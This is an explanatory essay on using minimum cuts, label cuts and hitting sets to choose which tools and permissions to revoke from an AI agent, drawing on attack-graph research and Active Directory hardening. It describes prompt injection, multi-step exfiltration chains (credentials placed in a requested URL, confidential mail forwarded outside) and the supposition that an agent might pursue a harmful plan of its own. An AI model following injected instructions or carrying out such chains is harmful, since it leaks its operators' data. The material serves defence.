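# Network interdiction as a way to choose which tools and permissions to revoke from an AI agent

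## Blocking every path: the minimum cut and an agent's tools

Network interdiction is a family of optimisation problems in which one side removes parts of a network, at a cost, and an opponent then chooses its best route through what is left. The field grew out of military planning, where the network is a railway or a supply line. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2015), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, list other uses, including drug interdiction and infection control in hospitals. In the simplest version, the first side wants to close every route from a start to a target. The minimum cut is the set of links that does this at the lowest total cost.

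The operator of an AI agent faces a similar problem. An agent with access to files, mail and the web can do harm by combining steps that look harmless individually. The operator can revoke tools, but each loss makes the agent less useful. A minimum cut could show which tools to revoke to block every harmful sequence with the least loss of usefulness.

As of December 2026 this is a proposal. No published system appears to compute such a set for a deployed agent before it starts work, though two come close. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) chooses an agent's tools in advance to limit how far an attacker can get. In its tests, the share of attacks that led to at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% with all tools available to 6.1%, but the method doesn't guarantee that every attack is blocked. *PACE* (2026) does use a minimum cut, but computes a new one before every tool call rather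 than once in advance.

### Agents, tools and harmful plans

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to call next. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. A permission limits what a call may do, such as which folder the agent may read or whom it may email.

According to Luo and colleagues, agent software usually settles authorisation once per session and then gives the agent every tool that the connected servers offer. In their benchmarks, agents had about 46 tools on average. This practice goes against the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the rights its task requires.

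The surplus matters because outsiders can sometimes steer an agent. In a prompt injection, a web page or an incoming mail contains an instruction, and the agent obeys it instead of treating it as data. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives the example of a mail agent that only has to summarise a message, so it needs no tool for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If it has these tools when it reads an attacker's message, the only defence is for the model to refuse the attacker's instructions.

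A harmful plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state the operator wants to rule out, even if the rules allow each action by itself. In a typical plan described in *Parallax* (2026), the agent reads a file with login credentials, writes the credentials into a web address and requests that address, which sends them to whoever runs the server.

A filter that inspects one call at a time sees little evidence of harm in such a case, because the harm comes from the combination of calls. Agents routinely read files and request web addresses for legitimate work, so a filter strict enough to stop the plan at one of these steps would also block much of that work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, likewise notes that the partial steps of an attack across several tools look benign in isolation.

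*ChainWatch* (2026) cites success rates above 90% against GPT-4.1, now an old model, for attacks made up of tool calls that each look harmless on their own. It also cites a review that found no published defence against such attacks up to April 2026, but that review covered only the literature on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *Parallax*, also from April 2026, proposes a defence that labels sensitive data where the agent first reads it and blocks labelled data from leaving over the network, however many steps lie in between.

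Labels of this kind take effect during the run. Interdiction would remove enough tools beforehand that the agent could not complete the plan, whether it adopted that plan because of an injected instruction, a mistake or some aim of the model's own.

### The agent's actions as a graph

To use interdiction, the operator has to draw the agent's possible actions as a graph. Each node is a state, such as "the agent holds the text of a confidential file". Each arc (a directed link) is a tool call that leads from one state to another. The start $s$ is the state before the agent has done anything, and the target $t$ is the state to rule out. A harmful plan is a path from $s$ to $t$. Each arc has a weight, the usefulness the operator gives up by removing it. The revocation set is the set of tools and permissions the operator takes away, and it succeeds if it removes at least one step from every harmful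 plan.

Consider an office assistant with five tools. The target $t$ is a leak, meaning that confidential text has left the company. In state $F$ the agent holds the text of a confidential file, and in state $M$ it holds a confidential email.

| Tool | Arc | What the call does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | $s \to F$ | opens a file in the company's folders | 4 |
| search_mail | $s \to M$ | finds and opens messages | 3 |
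| save_attachment | $M \to F$ | stores an attachment as a file | 1 |
| web_post | $F \to t$ | publishes the text of a file on the web | 2 |
| send_mail | $M \to t$ | forwards a message to an outside address | 4 |

The costs are invented. One can read them as the hours of staff work that each tool saves in a week. The graph contains three harmful plans:

- read_file, then web_post
- search_mail, then send_mail
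- search_mail, then save_attachment, then web_post

In this version, send_mail can only forward a message from the mailbox. If it could also send the text of a file, one tool would open two arcs, a complication that arises in attack graphs.

*On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) describes a basic model in which the interdictor moves first and the opponent then finds the best flow in the remaining network. Game theorists call a game with this order a Stackelberg game. An agent's operator therefore needs to do more than close the most likely plan. Removing web_post alone costs only 2 and closes two of the three plans, but an opponent who wants the leak will then use search_mail and send_mail.

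### The cheapest cut

Let $V$ be the set of nodes, $A$ the set of arcs and $c(u,v) \geq 0$ the cost of the arc from $u$ to $v$. A cut starts from a division of the nodes into a group $S$, which contains $s$, and the remaining nodes, which include $t$. The arcs of the cut are those that lead out of $S$, and the minimum cut is the cheapest such set:

$$\min_{\substack{S \subseteq V \\ s \in S,\; t \notin S}} \;\; \sum_{\substack{(u,v) \in A \\ u \in S,\; v \notin S}} c(u,v)$$

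Removing the arcs of a cut blocks every path from $s$ to $t$, because each path starts inside $S$ and ends outside it, so it must use an arc that leaves $S$. Arcs that lead back into $S$ do not need to be removed.

Any set of arcs whose removal blocks every path to $t$ contains a cut, and so costs at least as much as that cut. Let $S$ be the set of states the agent can still reach from $s$ after the removal. Every arc leading out of $S$ must have been removed, since otherwise the agent could also reach the state at its far end. These arcs form a cut because $S$ contains $s$ but not $t$.

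The office assistant has two states between start and target, each of which can fall on either side. That gives four cuts.

| States in $S$ | Tools removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | read_file, search_mail | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| $s, F$ | search_mail, web_post | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| $s, M$ | read_file, save_attachment, send_mail | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 |
| $s, F, M$ | web_post, send_mail | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The minimum cut removes search_mail and web_post, at a total cost of 5. Two simpler policies cost more, 7 for keeping the agent away from all confidential text and 6 for closing both exits. The minimum cut combines them by closing the way in for mail and the way out for files, so the agent can still read files.

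Revoking search_mail and web_post remains the minimum cut if their costs change, as long as neither cost exceeds 4 and the other three tools' costs stay fixed.

### Why the answer comes with a proof

Four cuts fit in a small table, but each additional intermediate state doubles the number of cuts, and a graph with 40 such states has more than a trillion, too many to list. Solving a second problem on the same graph, the maximum flow, makes listing them unnecessary.

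A flow assigns each arc a number between zero and the arc's cost, here called its capacity. At each node other than $s$ and $t$, the flow in must equal the flow out. The value of the flow is the net amount that leaves $s$. On a railway, the flow represents freight. In an agent's graph, it can be thought of as an amount assigned to each harmful plan, where the amounts for all plans that use a given tool add up to no more than that tool's cost. A successful revocation set removes at least one tool from every plan, so it must cost at least the sum of all the amounts. The value of any flow is therefore at most the cost of any cut.

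The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the two sides meet:

$$\text{value of the maximum flow} \;=\; \text{cost of the minimum cut}$$

Ford and Fulkerson (1954) proved the max-flow min-cut theorem for general networks in *Notes on Linear Programming*. They did this work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force.

For the office assistant, we can send 2 units of flow through the plan that uses read_file and web_post, and 3 through the plan that uses search_mail and send_mail. The flow through each tool is at most the cost of revoking it, and the total flow is 5, so every successful revocation set must cost at least 5. Removing search_mail and web_post costs exactly 5, so no successful set costs less. An auditor can confirm this with a few additions, without trusting or even seeing the program that found the cut.

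The same flow also leads to the cut. The classic procedure starts with no flow and repeatedly adds flow along any path with spare capacity. It can also take back flow that it sent along an arc earlier. For example, if it had started by sending one unit along the three-step plan through save_attachment, it would later have moved that unit to send_mail and reached the same total flow of 5.

When no path with spare capacity remains, the states still reachable from $s$ form the group $S$. In the example, read_file has 2 units of spare capacity, so $F$ is reachable, while search_mail and web_post are full. This gives $S = \{s, F\}$, the row of the table with the lowest total.

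Computers can find a minimum cut very fast, so computation is not an obstacle once an operator has a graph of reasonable size. *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* (2025) cites an exact, deterministic algorithm by van den Brand and colleagues that runs in time $m^{1+o(1)} \log U$ on a graph with $m$ arcs and whole-number capacities up to $U$. For large graphs, the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of arcs.

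The problem comes from the Cold War. In a secret study for the US Air Force, *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, Harris and Ross (1955) modelled the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as 44 districts with 105 connections. They found a flow of 163,000 tons and a cut of the same capacity, which they marked "The bottleneck". Their method of pushing freight through the network was not guaranteed to find the maximum flow, but this flow had to be the maximum because it equalled the capacity of a cut.

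Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, notes that Harris and Ross wanted to find the minimum cut, whereas Ford and Fulkerson later presented the problem as one about flow. Harris and Ross also warned against treating a network as a set of separate through lines, because traffic may take other routes even when all those lines are blocked. Similarly, an operator who blocks known attacks one at a time may leave other paths open to the agent.

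### When the budget is too small

Suppose the office can spare only 4 units of usefulness. None of the four cuts fits that budget, so at least one harmful plan will stay open. The office can still try to do as much damage to the opponent as the budget allows, but this is a different and much harder problem.

Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, state it with two numbers for each arc $k$: a capacity $u_k$ and a separate removal cost $r_k$. The defender sets $x_k = 1$ for each arc to remove and $x_k = 0$ for the others, within a budget $R$:

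$$\min_{x} \; \big(\text{maximum flow with capacities } u_k(1 - x_k)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k r_k x_k \le R$$

Royset and Wood call the task of stopping all flow at the lowest cost a "simpler version" of the budgeted problem. Wood had shown in *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) that the budgeted problem is NP-hard even when every arc costs the same to remove, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time as networks grow.

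Computing a minimum cut does not help much here either. Chestnut and Zenklusen observe that if some cut fits the budget, the defender should remove it, but if none fits, the cheapest cuts may be unrelated to the best use of the budget. They also proved that good approximate answers are about as hard to find as they are for another notoriously difficult problem, picking the most densely connected group of a given size from a network. Their algorithm guarantees only that the remaining flow is at most $2(n-1)$ times the best possible, where $n$ is the number of nodes, which is a weak guarantee for a large network.

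The problem is hard largely because the defender must either remove each arc entirely or leave it alone. If the defender can instead narrow arcs, using one unit of budget per unit of capacity removed, the remaining flow is $\max\{C - B, 0\}$, where $C$ is the minimum cut and $B$ is the budget (*On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks*, 2019). This variant is also hard if the budget needed per unit of capacity can vary arbitrarily between arcs. Particular cases can still be solvable. Royset and Wood computed the whole trade-off between budget and remaining flow on their test networks, ten to a hundred times faster than a version of their method that relied on a standard solver.

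How much a reduced flow helps an agent's operator depends on the harm. Halving an enemy's freight is useful to an air force, but cutting the routes by which an assistant can leak a document from three to one may help a company very little, because the opponent moves second and needs only one route. The budgeted version suits harms that grow with volume, such as spam or many small payments. For a leak, the full cut is the sensible goal, and the minimum cut shows how far short the budget falls, which for the office with a budget of 4 units is 1 unit.

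### What the calculation takes for granted

The proof that 5 is enough applies to the real assistant only as far as the graph is accurate. The operator must know all the arcs in advance, and they must stay the same during the run. If the company's file folder synchronises with a public website, for example, the graph is missing a route from $F$ to $t$, and cutting search_mail and web_post leaves that route open. Removing a tool must also prevent the agent from using it. Luo and colleagues assume for their own system that an agent cannot call a tool it has not received, even if an attacker persuades it to try. This requires a check outside the language model.

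The costs are estimates too. Harris and Ross called judging the capacity of a single railway line "largely an art", and so is judging the value of mail search to an office. The formula also adds up the costs as if each tool were useful independently of the others. That is doubtful in the example, because without search_mail the assistant can no longer find the messages whose attachments it was supposed to save, so the true loss is probably more than 5.

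Another assumption is that the operator can remove arcs one by one. This holds for the office assistant only because each of its tools opens exactly one arc.

Finally, every step in the graph needs only one predecessor. An agent in state $F$ needs nothing else to use web_post. If posting also required a password from somewhere else, the plan would need both the file and the password, and the operator could stop it by withholding either one. Ordinary arcs cannot express this requirement. If the file and the password were drawn as two separate arcs into the same step, they would look like alternatives, and the minimum cut would block both when blocking one would be enough.

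## Attack graphs: removing an action instead of an arc

Suppose the office assistant's send_mail tool can also send the text of a file, as most real mail tools can, so that it opens two arcs. If the operator revokes the tool, both arcs close and the operator loses its usefulness only once, but the minimum-cut formula would count that loss twice.

Researchers in network security met the same problem while studying intruders. An attack graph shows every way an intruder could reach a goal in a computer network. Each node is a state, such as "the intruder has an account on the mail server", and each arc is an attack that leads from one state to another. Security teams used to draw these graphs by hand, and Sheyner and Wing reproduce a wall-sized example from Sandia National Laboratories in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner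 and Wing (2002) considered this impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. They generated the graph by computer, then looked for the smallest set of attacks that, if prevented, would stop the intruder from reaching the goal.

### Generating the graph with a model checker

A model checker is a program that tests whether a formally described system can reach a forbidden state. Engineers use model checkers to find design errors in circuits and communication protocols.

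Jha and colleagues described a network as a list of facts: which services each machine runs, which machines can connect to or trust each other, and what rights the intruder has on each. Every attack has preconditions and effects. For example, to log in to a second machine without a password, the intruder needs an account on the first machine, and the second machine must trust the first. The effect is that the intruder gains an account on the second machine.

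A standard model checker stops at the first violation it finds. Jha and colleagues modified one, NuSMV, to return all of them. The modified program computes every state the intruder can reach from the start, then keeps only the states from which the goal is still reachable and the arcs between them. The resulting graph contains every attack the model allows, and each state and arc in it is part of at least one attack.

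Their worked example has two machines behind a firewall and an intruder outside who wants administrator rights on the machine that runs the database. The intruder has four kinds of attack, and one route uses all four. On that route, the intruder takes over the first machine through a flaw in its remote-access service, makes the second machine trust the first, logs in to the second, and exploits a faulty program there to become its administrator.

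Longstaff and Wing (2004) report in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* that the program took about 5 seconds on the small network. The model of that network has 91 bits, enough for $2^{91}$ states, but only 101 are reachable. After the researchers added two machines and four kinds of attack, the attack graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arcs and took two hours to build, though model checking took only five minutes of that.

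In the small network, three of the four attacks are each necessary for the intruder to reach the database, so preventing any one of them protects it. If only the remote-access flaw were fixed, the intruder could still reach the database but could no longer avoid setting off the intrusion alarm.

### One action on many arcs

The larger graph has 68,364 arcs but only eight kinds of attack. Each arc is labeled with its attack, and an administrator who prevents an attack deletes every arc with that label. Finding the lowest-weight set of labels to delete is called the minimum label cut problem. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (Zhang, 2020) points out that the ordinary minimum cut is the special case in which every arc has its own label.

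For an AI agent, the labels are its tools. In the changed office assistant, send_mail leads to the leak $t$ from both $F$ (a confidential file) and $M$ (a confidential email). Each of the four possible cuts now has two total weights, one counted by arc and one counted by tool.

| States in $S$ | Tools removed | Cost by arc | Cost by tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | read_file, search_mail | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
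| $s, F$ | search_mail, web_post, send_mail | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 9 |
| $s, M$ | read_file, save_attachment, send_mail | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 9 |
| $s, F, M$ | web_post, send_mail | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 6 |

A program that cuts individual arcs would choose the first row and revoke read_file and search_mail, at a cost of 7. The best choice is the last row, even though it has the highest cost when each arc is counted separately. Revoking web_post and send_mail has a cost of only 6 and leaves the assistant free to read everything.

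Since revoking a tool removes it from every step of every plan, the order of the steps no longer matters. A harmful plan can be treated as the set of tools it uses. If $c(x)$ is the cost of tool $x$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{R} \; \sum_{x \in R} c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \cap P \neq \varnothing \;\text{ for every harmful plan } P$$

A set $R$ that shares at least one element with every set on a list is a hitting set for that list. The office assistant's list has four plans:

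- read_file, web_post
- read_file, send_mail
- search_mail, send_mail
- search_mail, save_attachment, web_post

The agent could also use search_mail, then save_attachment, then send_mail. The list doesn't need to include this plan, because any revocation set that blocks the plan using only search_mail and send_mail also blocks the longer one. The four listed plans are minimal, meaning none of them contains another.

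Jha and colleagues proved that label cut and hitting set are equivalent problems. Every attack graph gives a list of sets, one for each combination of attacks with which the intruder can succeed. Any list of sets also gives an attack graph, which one can build by drawing a separate chain of arcs from $s$ to $t$ for each set and labelling the arcs with its elements. A fast method for label cuts would therefore solve every hitting set problem quickly. Hitting set is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. To check a revocation set, the operator deletes the arcs of the revoked tools and looks for a remaining path from $s$ to $t$.

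Finding the minimum is NP-hard even if no label appears on more than two arcs, according to *A tight quasi-polynomial bound for Global Label Min-Cut* (2022). In this example, send_mail appears on two arcs.

### Losing the proof of optimality

The flow argument that proved the minimum cut optimal still works for the changed office assistant. If we assign 2 to each of the first three plans and 0 to the fourth, the values of the plans that use any given tool add up to no more than that tool's cost. The four values total 6, so every successful revocation set costs at least 6.

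The minimum cost of blocking every harmful plan can be higher than the lower bound from the best assignment. Suppose there are three tools, each of cost 1, and any two of them together can do harm. The operator has to revoke two tools, at a total cost of 2, since any two that remain would form a harmful plan. The best assignment gives half a unit to each of the three plans, so the lower bound is only 1.5.

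For larger graphs the gap can be much wider. In *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps*, Zhang and Tang (2019) constructed label-cut problems in which the true minimum exceeds this kind of lower bound by a factor that grows almost as fast as the cube root of the number of arcs. An auditor can still verify that a revocation set works, but may therefore have no short proof that it is the minimum.

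### The greedy method

Jha and colleagues proposed a simple approximation. Choose the attack that occurs in the largest number of harmful plans, delete it together with all the plans it blocks, and repeat until no plan remains. They showed that the resulting set has at most $H(d)$ times as many attacks as the smallest one, where $d$ is the largest number of plans that share one attack and

$$H(d) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d} \;\le\; 1 + \ln d$$

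The bound grows slowly. If no attack occurs in more than 1,000 plans, the greedy set is at most about 7.5 times as large as the smallest one. The greedy set can also be the smallest possible. *Scenario Graphs and Attack Graphs* (Sheyner, 2004) applied the method to a network whose attack graph had 362 states and found a single action, a scan through a misconfigured web proxy, that every successful intrusion needed.

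This version counts attacks but does not account for the cost of preventing them. The usual extension divides each tool's cost by the number of open plans it would block and picks the tool with the lowest ratio. The same bound then applies to the total cost. In the office, no tool occurs in more than two of the four plans, so the greedy method's total cost is at most $H(2) = 1.5$ times the minimum, or 9.

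The result depends on how the program breaks ties. At the start, web_post costs 2 and blocks two plans, while save_attachment costs 1 and blocks one, so they tie at 1 per plan. If the program picks save_attachment, then read_file, web_post and send_mail tie at 2 per plan.

| First choice | Later choices | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| web_post | send_mail | 6 |
| save_attachment | web_post and send_mail, in either order | 7 |
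| save_attachment | read_file, then search_mail | 8 |

In the last two rows, the operator could restore save_attachment without reopening any plan. A final pass that restores every unnecessarily revoked tool would lower the results to 6 and 7, so the program could still miss the minimum. It also matters that the list contains only minimal plans. If it included the fifth plan, save_attachment would cost only 0.5 per plan, so the program would always start with it and would never return 6 without the final pass.

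Longstaff and Wing's report contains an even simpler procedure, which keeps adding the lowest-cost remaining attack to the set to be removed until the intruder can no longer succeed. Applied to the office, it revokes save_attachment, web_post and search_mail, and then one of the two tools with a cost of 4, for a total cost of 10. The report presents the result as minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough, but here revoking save_attachment is unnecessary, so this procedure also needs the final pass.

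A more serious weakness of the greedy bound is that $d$ can be enormous. Jha and colleagues give the example of a chain of $n$ stages, where the intruder can use or skip each stage's attack. The graph grows only in proportion to $n$, but it contains $2^n$ combinations of attacks. If one attack occurs in half of them, $H(d)$ is about $0.7n$, which is hardly better than the guarantee from preventing all $n$ attacks.

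Even counting the plans can be a problem. Jha and colleagues give a fast way to count them in acyclic graphs where no path uses the same attack twice. Al Ghazo and Kumar (2023), in *Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks*, object that attack graphs generally violate this condition, including those in their own case studies. An AI agent's attack graph would violate it too, since the agent can call the same tool repeatedly.

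### How close a fast method can get

Other algorithms work directly on the graph, without a list of plans, but their guarantees are weak. Zhang's algorithm, which allows for different costs, stays within a factor proportional to $n^{2/3}$ of the minimum, where $n$ is the number of states. The larger attack graph has 5,948 states, so $n^{2/3}$ is about 330, which is too large to give a useful bound for a network with eight kinds of attack.

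A much better general guarantee is unlikely. Zhang and Tang cite a proof that, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently (P = NP), no fast algorithm can always stay within a certain factor of the minimum. That factor grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the input size, but more slowly than any positive power of the input size itself. This is compatible with the greedy method's logarithmic bound because that bound uses the logarithm of the number of plans, which can be exponential in the size of the graph.

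Researchers have also looked for simpler graphs on which the problem becomes easy, with mixed results. *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019) proves that even when no path has more than two steps, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below $\sqrt{2}$ unless P = NP. In *Minimum Label k-Cut on Planar Graphs*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied the related task of deleting the fewest labels to break a network into at least $k$ pieces. They proved that it stays hard in $k$ even if each label occurs at most twice and no two cycles share an arc.

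These results all concern the worst case. An agent's operator has an easier problem because harmful plans tend to be short and the number of tools is modest, about 46 on average in the benchmarks of Luo and colleagues. Checking every subset of 46 tools would still mean checking some 70 trillion subsets. The operator can instead take any plan that is still open, try revoking each of its tools in turn, and repeat with whatever plans stay open. If every plan uses at most three tools and the operator is willing to revoke at most eight, this search can end in at most $3^8 = 6{,}561$ ways. Zhang cites a proof that the label cut is tractable in this sense when both the path length and the number of removed labels are small. An exact answer is therefore a realistic aim for an agent of this size.

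For larger graphs, Al Ghazo and Kumar propose a shortcut whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. It first merges states that can reach each other. It then moves backwards from the target, one step at a time, and records the labels on the arcs it crosses at each step. Each set of labels is a label cut, and the method returns the smallest. It matched the results of an exact method on an office network and a water treatment plant's control system, and ran more than 65 times faster.

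Two case studies are weak evidence for a shortcut without a guarantee, and it would fail on the original office assistant. It would find the cut of 6 next to the target and the cut of 7 next to the start, but miss the minimum cut of 5 because search_mail and web_post are at different distances from the leak.

### What the operator can actually switch off

So far the operator has chosen from a list of attacks or tools. In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, Noel, Jajodia and colleagues choose instead from the network's starting conditions, such as which services run and which machines may connect. They do this because an administrator cannot directly turn off an intermediate step. For example, to prevent "the intruder has an account on the second machine", the administrator must change one of the earlier conditions that lead to it. Several attacks may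 also depend on the same condition, so changing it stops them all. A list that gives each attack a separate cost would not show this saving.

An agent's operator likewise can only decide beforehand which tools, accounts and connections the agent receives, since no setting removes state $F$ itself. A single decision may cover several tools. Jha and colleagues allowed for this by distinguishing attacks from measures, each of which can prevent several attacks. They suggested first finding a small set of attacks, then a small set of measures that prevents them.

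Sheyner later pointed out that this two-step approach loses the guarantee. The available measures may be unable to prevent the chosen attacks, even though they could prevent a different set that would also be sufficient. Suppose the office cannot turn off outgoing mail. The first step still selects web_post and send_mail, and the second step fails, although the operator could have withdrawn read_file and search_mail for 7. Sheyner's remedy is to run the greedy method on the measures themselves, counting all the plans each one would block.

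The total cost of revoking access depends on how finely the operator can divide it. Suppose search_mail, save_attachment and send_mail all come through one mailbox connection, which the operator can only keep or cut as a whole. Cutting it costs 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. The operator has to cut it, because the agent can leak a confidential message with the mailbox alone, by finding the message and forwarding it. The operator must also block the plan that uses read_file and web_post, and the lowest-cost way is to revoke web_post, which costs 2. The total is 10, compared with 6 when the operator can revoke each tool separately.

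Permissions allow an even finer division. If the mail server let the assistant write only to addresses inside the company, both of send_mail's routes to the leak would be closed and internal mail would still work. The calculation would treat this restriction as a separate item, with a lower cost than removing the whole tool.

### Tools that can do everything

If a tool $x$ can complete a harmful plan alone, as the mailbox connection can, then every successful revocation set contains $x$. This is because $\{x\}$ is one of the sets on the list, and a successful revocation set contains at least one element of every set on the list. The only element of $\{x\}$ is $x$.

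The rule matters most for general-purpose tools. Many coding agents have a command shell, which can run almost any program on a computer. Suppose the office assistant gets one, and staff find it so useful that revoking it would cost 20. The shell can open a confidential file and send its contents to an outside server, so using it is a harmful plan by itself, and it must be revoked. The four earlier plans do not use the shell, so blocking them still costs 6, and the minimum total rises from 6 to 26.

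No choice among the other tools can avoid this, however easy they are to give up. A better algorithm would not help either, because 26 is the exact minimum. The operator can keep the shell only by changing what the shell can do.

For example, the operator could run the shell on a machine without network access. The agent could still open files with the shell, but it would need web_post or send_mail to send their text out, so revoking those two tools, at a loss of 6, would again be enough. Alternatively, the operator could leave the shell its network access but block its access to the company's files and mail. The agent could then use the shell to send out any text it had obtained with read_file or search_mail, so the operator would have to revoke those two tools, at a loss of 7. In both cases, the loss from restricting the shell must be added. The first restriction would be a large loss for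 a programmer whose agent needs to download software, while a programmer whose agent works only on public code might hardly notice the second.

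## Active Directory: revoking access rights in company networks

Removing access rights in company networks is the closest existing practice to revoking an agent's tools. Most large companies manage these rights with Active Directory, a Microsoft service that stores the accounts, computers and groups of a Windows network and the rights they have over each other. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) reports that up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies use it. Researchers have applied methods related to the minimum cut to such networks since 2009. They soon found that administrators turn down many of the removals that a program proposes, a problem that doesn't arise in the office example because its costs are invented.

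### From an ordinary account to the administrator

In the graph of an Active Directory network, each node is an account, a computer or a group. An arc means that whoever controls the first node can take control of the second. For example, there is an arc from an account to a group it belongs to, and from a group to a computer on which it has administrator rights. There is also an arc from a computer to every account logged in there, because Windows can leave login credentials in the computer's memory. An intruder who controls the computer can copy them and act as that user.

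An intruder usually starts with an ordinary account, often after a phishing email. If this account has administrator rights on a shared computer where someone from the IT department is logged in, the intruder can take over the computer, copy the IT employee's credentials and use that employee's rights to take over more computers. This can continue until the intruder controls a domain administrator account, which has full power over the network. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack.

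Microsoft recommends a design that prevents such paths. Every account and machine belongs to a tier, with the domain administrators in Tier 0. Nothing in a less privileged tier may control anything in a more privileged one, and administrators may not log in to less privileged machines. If companies followed this design, finding a cut would be trivial, since an administrator could delete every arc that leads to a more privileged tier. In practice, some people have several roles, others keep old rights when they change jobs, and administrators log in to machines they shouldn't. Ngo cites a 2025 report in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier 0.

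### Heat-ray: a cut without a fixed target

Dunagan and colleagues studied one large organisation with 197,631 computers. They used its stored access rights and 8.5 days of logins in March 2007 to build a graph of 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million arcs. Of 1,000 computers picked at random, 981 would each have let an intruder reach more than 1,000 others.

A minimum cut needs a start and a target, but here any computer could be either. Their system, Heat-ray, therefore looks for a sparsest cut, which has the lowest cost per pair of computers it separates. With $c(e)$ as the cost of removing arc $e$, the problem is

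$$\min_{C \subseteq A} \; \frac{\sum_{e \in C} c(e)}{\text{number of pairs of computers that } C \text{ separates}}$$

where a pair counts as separated if no path leads from the first computer to the second. Suppose there are 100 computers and every arc costs 1. Removing one arc might protect a single computer from the other 99, at a cost of 1/99 per pair. Removing five arcs might close every path from one half of the network to the other, which separates 2,500 pairs at a cost of 1/500 each, so the second cut is better.

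Finding the sparsest cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray uses a rough approximation that takes just under a minute. It computes a sample of shortest paths and estimates the benefit of removing each arc by counting the paths that cross it.

Nobody could set the costs of 4.5 million arcs by hand, so Heat-ray learns them. Every arc starts with a cost of 1. In each round, the program proposes 900 removals of single arcs or groups of arcs, and the administrator accepts some and refuses some. Heat-ray treats the cost of a removal as lower than its benefit if the administrator accepted it, and higher if the administrator refused it. It then fits a formula that predicts the cost of every arc from twelve simple counts, such as the number of accounts with an arc into its starting node, and uses the new costs in the next round.

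Over ten rounds, Heat-ray made 9,000 proposals, and 1,745 of them, about a fifth, were acceptable. The researchers judged this themselves, using guidelines they had written after working with the organisation's administrators. The ten rounds took less than three hours, including the time to examine the proposals. Simpler rules with a similar number of proposals left many more dangerous starting points:

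| Method | Computers, out of 1,000, from which an intruder could reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Restrict where the most powerful accounts log in | over 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines | over 503 |
| Both rules together | over 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The learned costs contributed less than the choice of cut. With all costs fixed at 1, the program left only 2.6% more starting points dangerous on average in the first two rounds, when the worst arcs were obvious, and 21.4% more in the next six.

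Many of the acceptable changes did not remove anyone's rights. From the third round on, most of them were requests that the owners of powerful accounts log in only on their own computers. Others were edits to maintenance scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account. The edited scripts used a temporary local account on each machine instead, and changing one such script took fewer than 20 lines of new code. The equivalent for an AI agent is to restrict how it uses a tool instead of revoking the tool.

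### Choke points

Heat-ray inspired BloodHound, a program that maps attack paths in an Active Directory network. Intruders use it to find the shortest path to the domain administrator, and defenders use it to find paths to close. SpecterOps, the company behind it, also sells a version that ranks choke points, which are rights or user habits that connect the rest of the network to its most sensitive part.

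According to Ngo's summary of the company's patent, the score of an arc from $u$ to $v$ is the number of nodes that can reach $u$, provided that $v$ can reach Tier 0. SpecterOps' *3 Foundational Pillars for Attack Path Management* (2022) gives an example in which 93% of users can reach Tier 0 through one choke point, while 41% and 10% can reach it through others.

The score is easy to explain to an administrator, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing an arc. If the same 93% of users can pass through either of two arcs, both score 93%, but removing only one blocks none of those users. Removing every arc that leads into Tier 0 would be a cut, but not necessarily the minimum cut, just as closing both exits was not the minimum cut in the original office example.

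### Blocking a fixed number of arcs

Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, assume that the defender can remove only $b$ arcs, which may be too few for a full cut. The intruder starts from one of $s$ accounts, chosen at random, and takes the shortest remaining path to the domain administrator. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95, so a longer path is less likely to work. If $B$ is the set of removed arcs, $A_b$ the set of arcs that may be removed and $d_i(B)$ the length of the shortest path left from account $i$, the defender solves

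$$\min_{B \subseteq A_b,\; |B| \le b} \;\; \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} 0.95^{\,d_i(B)}$$

An account with no path left contributes zero. With these numbers, lengthening a path from three steps to six only lowers the intruder's chance from 86% to 74%, so a good defender mostly tries to cut off whole accounts.

The problem is NP-hard even with a single starting account. However, Guo and colleagues point out that attack paths in real networks are short, with only a few steps between an intern's account and the chief executive's. The graph also resembles a tree, because companies tend to arrange access by department and then add exceptions. In an exact tree, every account has only one path to the top, and a greedy rule that repeatedly removes the single most useful arc is optimal.

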